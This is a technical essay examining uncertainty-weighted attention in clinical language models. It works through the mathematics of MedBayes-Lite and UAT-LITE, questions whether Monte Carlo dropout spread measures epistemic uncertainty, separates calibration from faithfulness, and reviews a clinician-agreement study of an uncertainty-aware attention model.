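# Uncertainty-weighted attention and the faithfulness of attention maps in clinical language models

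## Attention, uncertainty and what counts as a faithful explanation

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and uses attention to set how strongly each position in the text draws on every other. Uncertainty-weighted attention gives less weight to tokens whose internal representation varies when the model runs repeatedly on the same text with random noise. This is appealing in medicine because clinical notes mix measurements with guesses, and a model that relied on the measurements might be both safer and easier to check.

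In *MedBayes-Lite*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) stated the second of those hopes as a claim. The first version of their paper, from November 2025, described a framework that adds uncertainty estimates to existing clinical models without retraining them. They wrote that the model would down-weight tokens with high "epistemic variance" (roughly, uncertainty from gaps in what the model has learned), "resulting in clinically interpretable attention maps". An attention map shows how heavily the model weights each part of the text. Their example was a medical note containing "fever" and "possible viral infection". They wrote that the method correctly emphasises objective signs such as "WBC count elevated" (a raised white blood cell count, which often accompanies infection) and reduces the influence of speculative cues.

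The paper gives no measurement to support the example. None of its figures or tables shows an attention map, for this note or any other, and a later revision makes no empirical claim about the mechanism. The word "correctly" also needs a standard. A doctor would probably rank a laboratory value above a guess, so the emphasis agrees with medical judgement, but that agreement does not show whether the model used the white cell count to reach its answer.

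### How attention produces a map

The mechanism comes from the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (512 in the original base model), and adds a code for the token's position. It then computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each embedding. Loosely, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at a position, the key encodes what kind is available at a position, and the value is the information passed along.

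To find how strongly position $i$ draws on position $j$, the model multiplies the query of $i$ with the key of $j$ number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d_k$. The division stops the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The result is the attention logit $e_{ij}$, a raw score that can be negative. A function called the softmax converts one position's logits into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$:

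$$e_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(e_{ik})}$$

The weights are never negative, and for each position they sum to one.

In a text of three tokens, "WBC", "count" and "elevated", the logits from "elevated" to the three tokens might be 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Their exponentials are about 4.48, 0.61 and 1.65, which add up to 6.74. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The new vector at "elevated" is then 0.67 times the value vector of "WBC", plus 0.09 times that of "count", plus 0.24 times its own. An attention map shows the three weights as one row of shaded cells, but it doesn't show the value vectors.

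Attention weights are relative because they share a fixed total. If the logit of "WBC" falls, the weights of "count" and "elevated" rise even though their own logits haven't changed.

A real model repeats this calculation many times. Each repetition, called a head, has its own way of computing queries, keys and values. The original transformer had six layers of eight heads each in the part that reads the input, which makes 48 separate grids for a single sentence. From the second layer on, each input vector is a mixture produced by earlier layers and no longer represents a single word. Anyone who presents "the" attention map of a decision has therefore picked a head and a layer, or averaged over several, and that choice can change the map.

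Researchers have hoped that attention maps would explain the model since the design was introduced. Vaswani and colleagues inspected some of these maps and remarked that, as a side benefit, "self-attention could yield more interpretable models". More recently, *Explainability of Large Language Models*, a broad survey by Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), credits self-attention with helping to identify which words are salient for a prediction. The hope has some basis, because attention weights are numbers the model multiplies by rather than an explanation that a second program produces afterwards. But a number can be part of a computation without summarizing it, and researchers have disputed how far attention weights explain a decision since 2019.

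### Two kinds of uncertainty, and Monte Carlo dropout

The claim concerns one particular kind of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. A model that met a rare metabolic disease twice in training is epistemically uncertain about the third patient who has it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data. A breathless patient may have findings that fit pneumonia and heart failure equally well, and a million further training notes would not make that patient's note less ambiguous. (A further test might, but that is new information about the patient, not more training.)

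Hossain and colleagues draw the same distinction, between uncertainty from rare conditions and uncertainty from conflicting symptoms, but their example, "possible viral infection", does not fit it well. The phrase records a doctor's doubt about a patient, but it will have appeared very often in a clinical model's training data, so there is no obvious reason for the model to be epistemically uncertain about the words.

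Uncertainty-weighted attention measures epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, mainly to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on after training and running the same input through the network several times, with different units off each time. The average of the runs serves as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani derived this procedure as an approximation to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions include a measure of uncertainty, and it needs no change to the trained network. They also warned that people often misread a classifier's output probabilities as the model's confidence, since a network can assign a probability near one to an input unlike anything in its training data.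 Uncertainty-weighted attention applies the same procedure to single tokens. Token uncertainty $U$ is the spread of one token's embedding across the runs, and a penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much a high $U$ reduces the token's attention, with $\lambda=0$ turning the method off.

It is not settled whether the spread measures epistemic uncertainty. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) reports experiments in which small networks were fitted to a known curve after the training data had been removed from a stretch in the middle. Two Bayesian methods, a Gaussian process and a network with probability distributions over its parameters, became less certain inside the gap, as they should. The dropout estimate kept roughly the same width everywhere. Combining several separately trained networks gave a more sensible profile but took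 several times as much computation. These were toy problems with one or two input variables, far simpler than hospital notes, and the paper calls for more experiments before anyone rejects the method. It does advise against interpreting the spread as epistemic without an empirical check. This matters a good deal for the attention maps because they inherit whatever the spread measures.

### Calibration

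A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the illustration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and takes the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

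$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of predictions. A lower ECE is better. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with average confidence 0.9 and gets 75 right, then another 100 with average confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.075.

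That formula uses only the model's final answers and the correct ones, not its attention weights. Temperature scaling, a calibration method that Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective, divides the model's output scores by a single number, fitted on held-out data, before they become probabilities. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to compare models on more equal terms, since it adjusts confidence but not accuracy. It acts after the last attention layer, so it can sharply reduce a model's ECE without changing any of its attention maps.

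Guo and colleagues wrote that calibrated confidence is important for interpretability, which may have helped to blur the two ideas. They meant, more narrowly, that a trustworthy probability helps a user decide whether to rely on an answer that is hard to interpret, though the probability does not explain where the answer came from.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard terms for describing explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an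 explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A clinician who sees a convincing attention map is in much the same position.

A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), sharpens the separation: an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

Some of their rules for testing faithfulness are counterintuitive, especially to clinicians. Human judges should not assess faithfulness, because people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The tests should not use human-provided correct answers either, because an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes too. If a model misses a pulmonary embolism because it relied on something irrelevant, a faithful map of that decision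 should look wrong to a doctor. If a method always produces sensible-looking maps, that is, if anything, evidence against its faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also do not accept that a model is interpretable by design until this has been tested, and they cite attention as an example of a mechanism thought to be interpretable. They treat a heat map over a text as a claim that some parts mattered more than others. This claim can be tested by erasure, which means deleting the tokens marked as important to see whether the decision changes, or deleting the unimportant ones to see whether it stays the same. The test assumes that tokens contribute more or less independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes or no.

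*Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025), a paper on biomedicine, divides an explanation into evidence, meaning any information that comes out of the model, and the interpretation people give it. Applied to attention, the weights are evidence, and "The model decided on sepsis because of the white cell count" is an interpretation. That interpretation is faithful to the extent that it fits how the model uses the weights.

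*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists utility separately from the other two properties, defining it as whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, such as making a better decision. Jacovi and Goldberg use a deliberately absurd example to show why utility cannot stand in for faithfulness. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would bear no relation to how the system works.

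### One invented case

Suppose a hospital trains a model to estimate the probability that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from admission notes. One note has the printed heading "Sepsis pathway", followed by: "Fever for three days. Possible viral infection. WBC count elevated." The model gives a probability of 0.86. The attention map is dark over "WBC count elevated", pale over "possible viral infection" and nearly blank over the heading. A doctor finds the map entirely reasonable.

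Now an engineer deletes "WBC count elevated" and runs the note again. The probability goes from 0.86 to 0.85. The engineer restores the phrase and deletes the heading, and the probability drops to 0.30. In this hospital staff use that form only after a senior doctor already suspects sepsis, so in the training data the heading and the diagnosis nearly always came together. The model has learned to recognise the form. Its map is plausible and, for this decision, unfaithful. (The weights can mislead in this way because the heading has other routes to the output than the ones that the map happens to draw.)

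The model may still be well calibrated. As long as the hospital keeps using the form as before, about 86 of every 100 patients to whom the model gives 0.86 will have sepsis, because the senior doctors' suspicions are right about that often. The ECE is excellent even though the map is wrong about the reason for the prediction. If the model moves to a hospital that prints the heading on every admission note, it will report sepsis far too often, and nobody could have foreseen this from the maps. Rizzo and colleagues recall the classic version of this failure, an image classifier that recognised huskies by the snow around them.

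Uncertainty weighting would not obviously help here. It penalizes tokens whose embeddings vary between runs, and a printed heading that appears thousands of times in identical form is unlikely to vary much, so the penalty would probably not affect it.

### Which evidence bears on which property

The deletion test showed that the model's attention map was unfaithful, which neither the doctor's approval nor the ECE could have shown. A drop in ECE, such as the one reported for *UAT-LITE* (2026), a later method of the same family, is evidence only about confidence. Clinicians' ratings of a map, or its overlap with the words they would have underlined, are evidence of plausibility. If doctors make better decisions with the map than without it, the map has utility.

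To test whether an attention map is faithful, one has to intervene on the model, by removing tokens or replacing the attention weights and watching the output, or trace how information travels from a word to the answer. Mathematics can also help, mostly by ruling out some readings of the map, since the formula for the penalty shows how it changes the weight of a token with a given uncertainty. Only experiments on the trained model can establish which tokens it depends on.

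## The mathematics: what the penalty does and what token uncertainty measures

Uncertainty-weighted attention has two published versions. Both use the factor $\exp(-\lambda U)$, which equals 1 for a token with no uncertainty and shrinks towards zero as the token uncertainty $U$ grows. In the first version of their paper, Hossain and colleagues multiply the attention weight by this factor, after the softmax. *UAT-LITE*, which Hossain published with a partly different team in February 2026, multiplies the attention logit, before the softmax. The order matters because logits, unlike weights, can be negative. Shrinking a negative logit towards zero raises it, so the later version can give an uncertain token more attention.

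### Multiplying the weight

In MedBayes-Lite the new weight is

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\alpha_{ij}\,e^{-\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,e^{-\lambda U_k}}$$

where $U_j$ is the uncertainty of the token that position $i$ draws on, and the denominator makes the row sum to one again. If one replaces each $\alpha$ by its softmax formula, the same sum of exponentials appears in every term and cancels, which leaves

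$$\tilde\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij}-\lambda U_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik}-\lambda U_k)}$$

Multiplying the attention weight by $e^{-\lambda U_j}$ and renormalising is the same as subtracting $\lambda U_j$ from the logit. The paper's later revision writes the penalty as this subtraction but sets $\lambda=0$ in every experiment.

Suppose a position has logits of 2, 1 and −1 for three tokens, the token uncertainties are 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and $\lambda=1$. Without the penalty, the weights are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Subtracting the penalty changes the logits to 1.9, 0.9 and −2, and the weights to 0.720, 0.265 and 0.015. The penalty behaves as its proponents describe, with the uncertain token losing more than half its weight and the other two sharing the lost weight in proportion to their original weights.

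Only differences in uncertainty between tokens affect the weights, however. If every token's $U$ rises by the same amount, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor and the weights don't change. A note in which every word is equally unfamiliar would therefore get the same attention map as without the method. Hossain and colleagues instead predict uniformly low attention when nearly all the tokens are noisy, as in a badly transcribed report, but weights that sum to one cannot all fall. The prediction does fit their pseudocode, which multiplies the weights by the penalty but doesn't renormalise them. Without that step, the three weights in the example would add up to 0.886, and even the certain tokens would lose a little weight. When "possible viral infection" gets paler on the map, "WBC count elevated" therefore gets darker under the formula but not under the pseudocode.

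The penalised map is also harder to interpret than the original. A low weight on "possible viral infection" could mean that the query and the key did not match, or that $U$ was high. To tell which, a reader would need to see the map before and after the penalty.

### Multiplying the logit

The formula in *UAT-LITE* is

$$\tilde e_{ij}=e_{ij}\,e^{-\lambda u_{ij}}$$

followed by the usual softmax. The quantity $u_{ij}$ depends on the variant. In the query-only variant it is $U_i$, the uncertainty of the position that does the reading. In the key-only variant it is $U_j$, the uncertainty of the token it reads. Another variant adds the two. The value-only variant leaves the logits alone and shrinks the value vector of token $j$ by $\exp(-\lambda U_j)$, and a last one combines query, key and value. The team made query-only the default because it gave the best balance of calibration and accuracy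 in their tests.

Query-only does not do what the name "uncertainty-weighted attention" suggests. For a given position $i$, $U_i$ is a single number, so one factor $c_i=\exp(-\lambda U_i)$ multiplies every logit in the row. The ratio of any two weights becomes

$$\frac{\tilde\alpha_{ij}}{\tilde\alpha_{ik}}=\exp\bigl(c_i\,(e_{ij}-e_{ik})\bigr)$$

Since $c_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the gaps between logits narrow and the row moves towards equal weights, with the order of the tokens unchanged. This amounts to temperature scaling of one row of attention. The formula for how much other positions draw on token $j$ does not include that token's uncertainty, so an uncertain token is not penalised in the attention it receives. It only spreads its own attention more evenly. The team describes the method as downweighting the contributions of unstable tokens, a description that fits the key-only variant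 better than the default.

Flattening also raises the smallest weights. If the reading position in the example has an uncertainty of 1, the three weights become 0.494, 0.342 and 0.164. The third token's weight was 0.035 before, so it now gets nearly five times as much attention.

Key-only applies the penalty to the right token, but it shrinks logits towards zero, which lowers positive logits, as intended, and raises negative ones. In the example, the logits 2, 1 and −1 become 1.81, 0.90 and −0.37, giving weights of 0.659, 0.267 and 0.075. The last token, which is the most uncertain, has doubled its share. More generally, when only one token is uncertain, its weight always rises if its logit is negative, and no weights change if its logit is zero, however uncertain it is.

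| What happens to the logits 2, 1, −1 | Token 1 (U = 0.1) | Token 2 (U = 0.1) | Token 3 (U = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| Subtract λU (MedBayes-Lite) | 0.720 | 0.265 | 0.015 |
| Multiply, key-only | 0.659 | 0.267 | 0.075 |
| Multiply, query-only, reader's U = 0.1 | 0.680 | 0.275 | 0.045 |
| Multiply, query-only, reader's U = 1 | 0.494 | 0.342 | 0.164 |

The doubling matters even though tokens with negative logits get little attention, because the position of zero is arbitrary. Adding 3 to all the logits gives 5, 4 and 2, and the ordinary weights are still 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, because the softmax responds only to differences. Under the key-only penalty, the uncertain token now falls to 0.016 instead of rising to 0.075. The attention pattern and the uncertainties are the same in both cases, but the penalty acts in opposite directions. Ordinary training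 does not favor any position for zero, since the shift has no effect on the network's output. Whether the penalty suppressed or promoted an uncertain token would therefore depend on chance in each head.

The value-only variant avoids this problem but creates another. It reduces what an uncertain token contributes without changing the attention weights in that layer, so the layer's attention map would not show the mechanism's effect even if it worked perfectly.

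### Is it an additive logit penalty?

*UAT-LITE* also tests two alternatives to the exponential factor: a linear one, $1-\lambda u$, cut off at zero, and a reciprocal one, $1/(1+\lambda u)$. All three gave similar results on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test on which the model had to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. One reason the paper gives for keeping the exponential is that it acts as "an additive logit penalty". It supports this with the equation $\log\tilde a_{ij}=\log a_{ij}-\lambda u_{ij}$, where $a_{ij}$ denotes the attention logit.

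The equation is correct for positive logits but does not support the description. It subtracts $\lambda u$ from the logarithm of the logit, which multiplies the logit by $e^{-\lambda u}$. An additive penalty on the logit would be $\tilde a_{ij}=a_{ij}-\lambda u_{ij}$, which is the MedBayes-Lite formula. Negative logits have no real logarithm, so the equation fails for exactly the tokens that the penalty pushes the wrong way.

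This error probably comes from confusing logits with weights. The caption to the comparison calls $a_{ij}$ the attention weight, and the logarithm of a weight is the logit minus a constant for the row. The description would be right if the method multiplied the weights by the factor, but the formula applies the factor before the softmax.

The comparison could not have exposed the error, because all three candidates multiply the logit by a factor that is never negative, and they share the behaviour in the table above. The factors are also nearly equal when $\lambda u$ is small. At $\lambda u=0.1$ they are 0.905, 0.900 and 0.909. Including true subtraction as a fourth candidate would have been more informative.

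### What dropout does to an embedding

Even the subtractive formula helps only if $U$ is high for the right tokens. *UAT-LITE* defines $U$ as the standard deviation of each coordinate of the token's embedding across $M$ dropout runs, averaged over the coordinates. The pseudocode for MedBayes-Lite uses the average squared distance from the mean embedding instead. UAT-LITE measures $U$ at the embedding layer, before attention has mixed in any context, and reuses it in every later layer. Apart from any effect of position, "infection" therefore has the same expected uncertainty in "possible viral infection" as in "confirmed viral infection", so its $U$ does not reflect the doubt a doctor expresses with "possible".

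It is easy to work out what the measurement should give, although neither paper does so. The following derivation is new and rests on four assumptions. Dropout acts directly on the embedding; it switches off each coordinate independently with probability $p$; it divides the surviving coordinates by $1-p$, which is the standard convention; and nothing before it is random. A coordinate with value $z$ then becomes 0 with probability $p$ and $z/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$. Its mean is still $z$, and its variance is

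$$(1-p)\,\frac{z^2}{(1-p)^2}-z^2=\frac{p}{1-p}\,z^2$$

so its standard deviation is $|z|\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The UAT-LITE team sets $p=0.1$ for embeddings, which makes this exactly $|z|/3$. With enough runs, $U$ is simply one third of the average absolute value of the embedding's coordinates. An embedding with the two coordinates 0.6 and −0.3 has $U=0.15$, and doubling both coordinates gives 0.30.

The same steps applied to the squared version in MedBayes-Lite give the squared length of the embedding times $p/(1-p)$. MedBayes-Lite also adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings. The noise has the same variance for every token, so its expected contribution to $U$ is also the same for every token and drops out of the subtractive formula.

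These expressions don't include how often the token appeared in training. The spread of each coordinate is one third of its size, whether the token is a word that appears in every note or a drug name that appeared twice. Training does determine the embeddings, so if it gave rare tokens longer ones, $U$ would be higher for those tokens. But $U$ would then reflect embedding length, which one can read directly from the model without running it ten times. Rare disease names are also difficult because the model often splits them into pieces that are common elsewhere, and no measurement on the separate pieces can show that their combination is new.

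The assumptions seem reasonable for BERT, the encoder model used in most of the UAT-LITE experiments. In standard implementations, BERT applies dropout to the embeddings immediately after layer normalisation, which brings the coordinates of each token to a common scale. If all the embeddings have nearly the same size, $U$ is nearly the same for every token, so the penalty can do little to distinguish between tokens. If the code measures $U$ elsewhere, such as after a trained layer, the derivation does not apply as it stands, because the spread would then depend on that layer's parameters too.

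### The published diagnostics

*UAT-LITE* reports several checks on the concern about embedding size, using the benchmarks SQuAD 2.0 and MNLI. In MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

If $U$ measures the size of the embedding, it should correlate with the embedding's length, but the correlation was close to zero (−0.007 on MNLI and −0.026 on SQuAD), and rank correlations were hardly different. This appears to count against the derivation. However, if the embeddings barely differ in length, random error in $U$ could hide the correlation. A second check suggests that this is what happened.

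In this check the team multiplied the embeddings by 0.5, 2 or 4 and tested whether the tokens kept their order when ranked by $U$. The rank correlation with the original order was only 0.20 to 0.23 on MNLI and 0.10 to 0.15 on SQuAD. Sensitivity to scale alone would not reorder the tokens, although the team calls this result "bounded scale sensitivity". If $U$ is proportional to embedding size, doubling every embedding doubles every $U$, and if layer normalisation cancels the rescaling, every $U$ stays the same. Either way the order is preserved, so the rank correlation should be close to 1.

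Sampling noise could produce the reshuffling. With a dropout rate of 0.1 and ten runs, the default, a given coordinate has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35, of never being switched off. More than a third of the coordinates would therefore show no spread, and the spread of the rest would depend on how often they happened to be switched off. Averaging over BERT's 768 coordinates removes most of this variation but leaves a random error of about 3 per cent in each token's $U$, assuming the coordinates are roughly bell-shaped in distribution. Two independent measurements with that much error would correlate at 0.1 to 0.2 if the true differences between tokens were only 1 or 2 per cent. Differences that small are plausible after layer normalisation, though nobody has published the figure for these models.

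At the original scale, the calibration error, accuracy and other scores in the rescaling test match those that the team reports elsewhere for an alternative definition of $U$, the coefficient of variation (the spread divided by the mean). They match to four decimals on both benchmarks, so the team probably used this definition in the rescaling test. Under the derivation above, the coefficient of variation is one third for every coordinate of every token, so a ranking based on it would be almost entirely noise. Measuring $U$ twice at the original scale with fresh dropout and correlating the two rankings would settle this, but the published table has no such repeat. If that correlation is also about 0.2, noise explains the result without any effect of scale.

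The estimate of $U$ is even noisier during the runs. To avoid circularity, each run uses the estimate from the runs before it. The first run has no estimate, and the second has only one embedding per token, which is too few to compute a spread. The penalty can therefore act only from the third run onwards, starting with two samples per token. With $M=3$, a setting the team also tested, it acts in only one run.

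The rankings by $U$ changed drastically, but the attention patterns hardly changed. Their cosine similarity with the originals, where 1 means the same pattern, never fell below 0.979. The team interprets this as robustness, but a less favourable explanation is that $U$ has little influence on attention. At the default $\lambda=0.5$, a token with $U=0.200$ gets a factor of 0.905 and a token with $U=0.206$ gets 0.902. If $U$ typically differs between tokens by about 3 per cent, as it does here, no one would see the effect on an attention map.

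The check on alternative definitions supports the same suspicion. The team replaced the average standard deviation with the total variance over all coordinates, and then with a normalised coefficient of variation. All four reported scores were identical to four decimals on both benchmarks. The plain coefficient of variation changed them slightly, for example from 79.1 to 78.7 per cent accuracy on MNLI. A sum of 768 variances and an average of 768 standard deviations normally differ greatly in size, so with a fixed $\lambda$ they should produce very different penalties. Either the code brings them to a common scale first, or the penalty has almost no effect on the output. The team concludes that the method does not depend on one arbitrary definition. This is a fair reading of the results, but a quantity with no effect would also pass the check.

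A test with 200 MNLI examples gave a similar result. The team put "It is not true that" in front of a sentence and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. Three ways of averaging the spread gave drops of 0.078, 0.082 and 0.082, and applying layer normalisation before the measurement barely changed them. The ordinary model, which has no token uncertainty, showed a drop of 0.083.

The best evidence that $U$ carries some information is its correlation with the uncertainty of the model's answers, which the team measured in two ways. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several answers, and mutual information is high when predictions differ between dropout runs. On MNLI, the rank correlations with $U$ were 0.37 for entropy and 0.41 for mutual information, which pure noise in $U$ would not produce. On SQuAD, they were −0.02 and 0.17. Ordinary linear correlations were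 below 0.08 throughout.

Even the MNLI result may not support the penalty. Entropy and mutual information are measured for a whole text, so all its tokens share one value. A correlation can arise because average $U$ differs between texts, while the subtractive and key-only penalties depend on differences between tokens within one text. The team controlled for embedding length but reports no correlation within texts. The weak SQuAD figures are hard to interpret because the model in these diagnostics was right about 50 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers, so its uncertainty on that task was not a meaningful standard.

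The paper's breakdown of prediction variance by layer also suggests that the embedding layer is a poor place to measure uncertainty. For a SQuAD question the passage could not answer, the embedding layer contributed 3.6 per cent of the variance and the late attention layers 12.5 per cent. For an answerable question, the figures were 3.7 and 12.6 per cent. These are only two examples, but in both, most of the variance arose after the point where UAT-LITE measures $U$, and the embeddings contributed almost the same share whether or not the question had an answer.

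If $U$ is nearly constant across tokens, the default method multiplies every attention logit in the network by roughly the same number, slightly below 1. This softens attention, which might well make the model's answers less extreme and so improve calibration, even if the method hasn't identified which words are uncertain. One could test this by shuffling $U$ between tokens, or replacing it with its average, and checking whether the benefit remains. The paper's ablations include neither control.

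### The wider dispute over Monte Carlo dropout

The case for reading dropout spread as epistemic uncertainty starts from Gal and Ghahramani's derivation. The *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls their Bayesian account widely accepted and notes that the alternatives, Bayesian networks and ensembles, make training much more complex. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) credits Monte Carlo dropout with practical improvements in locating a camera from its images and in dividing images into labelled regions, though it also urges users to keep some of the technique's properties in mind.

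The Bayesian reading is still current. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) presents repeated runs with dropout as a way to quantify epistemic uncertainty and to get unbiased estimates of the prediction's mean and variance within a Bayesian framework. These estimates are unbiased only with respect to the approximate distribution over networks that dropout defines. More runs make the estimates more precise, but they do not bring that distribution closer to the true posterior, which is the distribution the training data would justify. The dispute is about the gap between these two distributions.

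Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the method risks confident false predictions, according to *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety. The survey also reports that the method gives less diverse estimates than ensembles of separately trained networks. In 2021, Le Folgoc and colleagues questioned whether the method is Bayesian at all. Djupskås and colleagues cite them alongside other critics, who found that the method's results depend strongly on the dropout parameters and compare badly with true Bayesian posteriors.

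Besides the experiments with a gap in a one-dimensional curve, Djupskås and colleagues ran a harder test with two input variables. They took all the training points from outside a circle and put a pattern of ripples inside it. The dropout network had 10,000 training points, and the Gaussian process, their Bayesian benchmark, had 500. The Gaussian process's estimated uncertainty rose inside the circle. The dropout network's was no higher there than elsewhere, although its errors inside were large. In some experiments, its estimated uncertainty was even lower where it had no data than where it had plenty. They had expected the two methods to behave alike, given the claim that dropout approximates a Gaussian process.

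Defenders of dropout can point out that these networks were small and had a fixed dropout rate of 0.15, while *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* describes extensions that learn a separate rate for each layer from the data. In *UAT-LITE*, however, the rates are fixed for all tasks. Djupskås and colleagues also concede that total uncertainty matters more for decisions than the epistemic part, so a method that mislabels its uncertainty could still be useful. For predictions, dropout spread may therefore contain some epistemic uncertainty, depending on the application.

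That conclusion does not carry over to tokens. When dropout noise passes through trained layers to the output, its spread depends on what those layers have learned, so the training data can influence it. UAT-LITE measures token uncertainty before any of those layers, where the spread of an embedding is one third of its size even if Gal and Ghahramani are entirely right about predictions.

Hossain and colleagues warn that dropout may underestimate epistemic uncertainty for rare diseases and unfamiliar terminology. If $U$ were too low for these words, the penalty on them would be too weak, and the attention map would show them darker than it would with a correct estimate.

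## Agreement with clinicians and other human judgements

Hossain and colleagues do not report any clinician's assessment of MedBayes-Lite's attention maps. The nearest substitute comes from an older model with a similar aim. In *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a network on health records to learn how uncertain each attention weight was, then compared the features it attended to with the ones clinicians picked.

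### An attention weight with its own variance

The model extends RETAIN, a 2016 network that reads a patient's measurements one time step after another. RETAIN computes an attention weight for each time step with a softmax. It also computes weights for the features within a step, using the function tanh, which turns any logit into a number between −1 and 1. In the uncertainty-aware version each logit $z$ is a random draw instead of a fixed number:

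$$z\sim\mathcal N\bigl(\mu(x,\omega),\,\sigma^2(x,\omega)\bigr),\qquad a=\pi(z)$$

Here $x$ is the patient's record, $\omega$ is the network's parameters, and $\pi$ is the softmax or tanh. The same layer produces the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, with separate parameters for each. The model can therefore attend to heart rate equally strongly in two patients, with little noise in one and a lot in the other. An earlier kind of random attention can't do this because it switches weights on and off by a biased coin toss, and the probability of a coin toss also fixes its variance.

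Computing the exact distribution of $z$ and $\omega$ given the training data is intractable. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution and maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the correct labels. The bound rewards accurate prediction and subtracts two penalties, one for $\omega$ and one for $z$, which measure how far the simpler distribution departs from the model's prior assumptions. For $\omega$, Heo and colleagues use Gal and Ghahramani's dropout approximation, which reduces the penalty to ordinary weight decay. For $z$ they set the simpler distribution equal to the model's own, so the penalty vanishes. This leaves

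$$\sum_n \log p\bigl(y^{(n)}\mid \tilde z^{(n)},x^{(n)}\bigr)-\gamma\lVert M\rVert^2$$

where $\tilde z$ are the sampled logits, $M$ is the set of weights on which dropout acts, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the decay.

Apart from the decay term, this objective rewards only prediction. Training can produce a large $\sigma$ for measurements where noise reduces overconfidence or does little harm to the fit, and these need not be the ones a clinician would call unreliable.

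The noise weakens attention because the weights are averaged over random draws. A feature logit of 1 gives a weight of tanh 1, or 0.76. If the logit has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the average weight is about 0.35, because many draws are negative and partly cancel the positive ones. A feature with zero weight contributes nothing, so noise reduces the average influence of positive and negative weights alike. *UAT-LITE* multiplies logits that have no such neutral value.

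Unlike uncertainty-weighted attention, Heo and colleagues' model learns its variances from labelled patients and has no penalty formula. It is also meant to capture both kinds of uncertainty, with dropout covering the epistemic part and $\sigma$ covering the part that varies from patient to patient. Its readers see a separate strength and uncertainty for each feature, whereas a penalised map combines the two in a single shade.

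### Clinicians' choices and the model's

Heo and colleagues tested the model on six prediction tasks. Four used 4,000 intensive care records, with 36 physiological signals over 48 hours, to predict death, a stay under three days, a cardiac condition and recovery from surgery. The other two predicted pancreatic cancer from up to 11 years of check-ups and sepsis from the first 48 hours after admission. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Compared with RETAIN, it rose from 0.765 to 0.783 for death and from 0.797 to 0.802 for sepsis. The paper describes the gains as significant, but the reported margins of error are 0.01 to 0.02, so several of the gains are within them. Calibration improved more clearly, with a lower expected calibration error on all six tasks (from 7.2 to 4.2 per cent for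 death).

The model could also output "I don't know" when its prediction varied too much over 30 noisy runs. At the same share of correct answers, it gave fewer wrong ones than RETAIN with Monte Carlo dropout. This is useful in a hospital, where a doctor could review the deferred cases, but like calibration, it is not evidence about the attention weights.

To compare the models with clinicians, Heo and colleagues randomly chose a man and a woman from each of ten age groups, about 20 patients in all. Clinicians marked the variables they considered meaningful, 132 per record on average, and these served as the correct answers. The uncertainty-aware model selected 87 per cent of the variables the clinicians had marked and left out 82 per cent of those they had not. RETAIN's figures were 75 and 68 per cent.

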